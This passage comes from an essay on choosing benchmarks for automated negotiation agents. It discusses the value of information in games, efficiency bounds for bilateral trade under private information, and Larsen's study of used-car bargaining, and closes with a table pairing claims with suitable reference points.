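Theorists have found many kinds of game in which information can hurt the player who receives it. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which information benefits everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. The only class of games in which it never hurts the recipient is zero-sum games (where one player's gain is always the other's loss) in which the players share the same beliefs. Price negotiation isn't zero-sum, because both sides lose if the talks fail.

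The losses arise in different ways. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), one player can pay for a chance to see the other's move. In one of the games, lowering the price reduces that player's payoff, because the opponent switches to a move that can't be exploited. The player would rather commit to ignoring the information but cannot. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, study games in which one player knows more about the underlying facts than the other. The better-informed player may earn less in the only equilibrium, because it can be less sure of what its rival will do. In a negotiation, an agent might know exactly what every deal is worth but be less able than its opponent to predict the other side's next move.

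Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects to the usual way of showing such losses, which is to compare equilibria of two different games. Neyman instead places both situations in one larger game of incomplete information, and shows that a player is then no worse off when only that player's information improves. In the quality example, this seems to be the comparison between the first two rows, where the seller gains. The objection is sound, and it shows that the seller loses because the buyer knows the seller is informed. But a designer deciding whether to give an agent more data often can't keep that decision secret, and then the third row is the relevant one.

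*Positive value of information in games*, by Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, describes a class of games in which all players benefit from knowing more, because a single outcome is best for all of them. Few negotiations have such an outcome. Of the efficient deals in the price and delivery example, the buyer's favourite is the seller's least favourite.

A substitution test in the style of 2012 gives one agent better information and leaves its opponents' code unchanged, so it measures the value of that information when the opponents don't know the agent has it. In the 2024 league, by contrast, every entrant knew that all agents would receive their opponent's true utility function, and could design an agent accordingly. To measure the value of openly held information, a tester has to let the opponents' designers, or the algorithm that trains the opponents, respond to it.

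### The best total under private information

In the quality example, the seller could not use its knowledge without scaring off the buyer. A different protocol would not help. Let $x(q)$ be the probability that a seller with quality $q$ sells under some protocol. By the argument that led to the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, the protocol must give this seller an expected gain of at least $\int_q^1 x(s)\,ds$, or it would pretend that its good was better than it is. Averaged over all qualities, the seller's required gain and the gain that the trades create are

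$$\int_0^1 s\,x(s)\,ds \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac12\int_0^1 s\,x(s)\,ds.$$

The seller needs twice as much as the trades produce, so the buyer loses unless $x$ is 0 throughout. The full-information total is 0.25, but voluntary trade can reach a total of at most 0.

The best protocol does better when each side knows its own value and the two values are independent. With uniform values, it reaches 84.4% of the full-information gains. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best protocol's share is never below one half for any independent distributions with finite expected gains. Earlier work had only placed this worst case between 0.317 and 0.736. The bound is tight, meaning that some distributions come arbitrarily close to one half. So in a negotiation over one item, a pair of agents that obtains 50% of the full-information total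 may be doing badly or as well as any pair could. The tester has to calculate the best achievable share for the actual distributions to know which.

If the values are correlated, even the guarantee of one half disappears. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) reports that no budget-balanced protocol can then guarantee any fixed share of the gains. It also reports that the best protocol for independent values guarantees about 0.888 of the full-information *welfare*, which is the item's value to whoever ends up with it. This figure is not comparable with the guarantee of one half, because welfare also counts the item's value to a seller who keeps it. In the uniform case, the same protocol reaches 96% of the welfare but only 84% of the gains. A tester who reports total utility without subtracting the reservation values inflates the percentage in the same way.

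Private information doesn't always lower the highest total the agents can reach. In the price and delivery example, low-slow gives both agents 0.7, and a seller accepts it whether its reservation value is 0.3 or 0.5. The buyer doesn't need to know which, so the full-information total of 1.4 remains a fair standard. For other small domains with a few possible types on each side, a tester can find the highest total by linear programming. The unknowns are the probabilities of each offer for each pair of types, and the constraints are that no type gains by posing as another and that none does worse than with no deal.

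Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, measured the gap between the two ceilings for wholesale used cars in the United States, using about 265,000 sequences of offers between dealers and the owners of the cars. Each car first goes through an auction with a secret minimum price, and if the bidding falls short, the highest bidder and the seller bargain by alternating offers. Larsen estimated the buyers' values from the auctions and bounded the sellers' values using their replies to the first offer, so the results are ranges.

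| Loss per negotiation | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by fleet and leasing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bargaining, compared with the best under private information | $377–1,123 | $223–834 |
| Actual bargaining, as a share of the full-information gains | 17–23% | 12–20% |

Private information alone accounted for only $9 to $59. The best protocol under private information would have a trade rate 3 to 16 percentage points lower than full information allows, but the lost trades were worth little. In this market a tester could use either ceiling and reach the same conclusion. About 35% of the negotiations failed, and in more than half of those the buyer valued the car more than the seller did.

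This doesn't prove that the dealers bargained badly. Larsen points out that they may have settled into an inefficient equilibrium, or that alternating offers may be a poor protocol whichever equilibrium they play. The ideal protocol also requires its designer and both traders to have common knowledge of the probabilities, which is the assumption Wilson criticised. So although the ceiling under private information is a fairer benchmark than the full-information total, agents using an ordinary protocol may still be unable to reach it.

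### Which reference supports which claim

Most of these errors come from using one reference for every purpose. Testers can avoid them by writing down the claim, then choosing a reference suited to testing it.

| Claim | Reference that can support it | What must also hold |
|---|---|---|
| The two agents found an efficient deal | The nearest Pareto-optimal offer | The tester has both true utility functions |
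| The deal was fair | The Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, by name | The calculation uses the true reservation values |
| The pair achieved most of the possible joint gain | The max-sum solution, measured from no deal | One unit of utility means the same to both agents |
| The pair did as well as private information allows | The highest expected total compatible with honest reporting and voluntary participation | The probabilities of the types match the test |
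| The agent took all that a rational opponent would give up | The agent's one-sided best offer | The opponent accepts any deal better than no deal, and nothing worse |
| The agent got as much as it could from this program | The best reply to the program's code that a search can find | The code stays the same |
| The agent's opponent model is good | The same agent with no model and with the true utility function | The gain from the true function is well above the noise |
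| The agent would gain from knowing more | The best strategy with the information and the best strategy without it | The tester states whether the opponent knows and can adapt |
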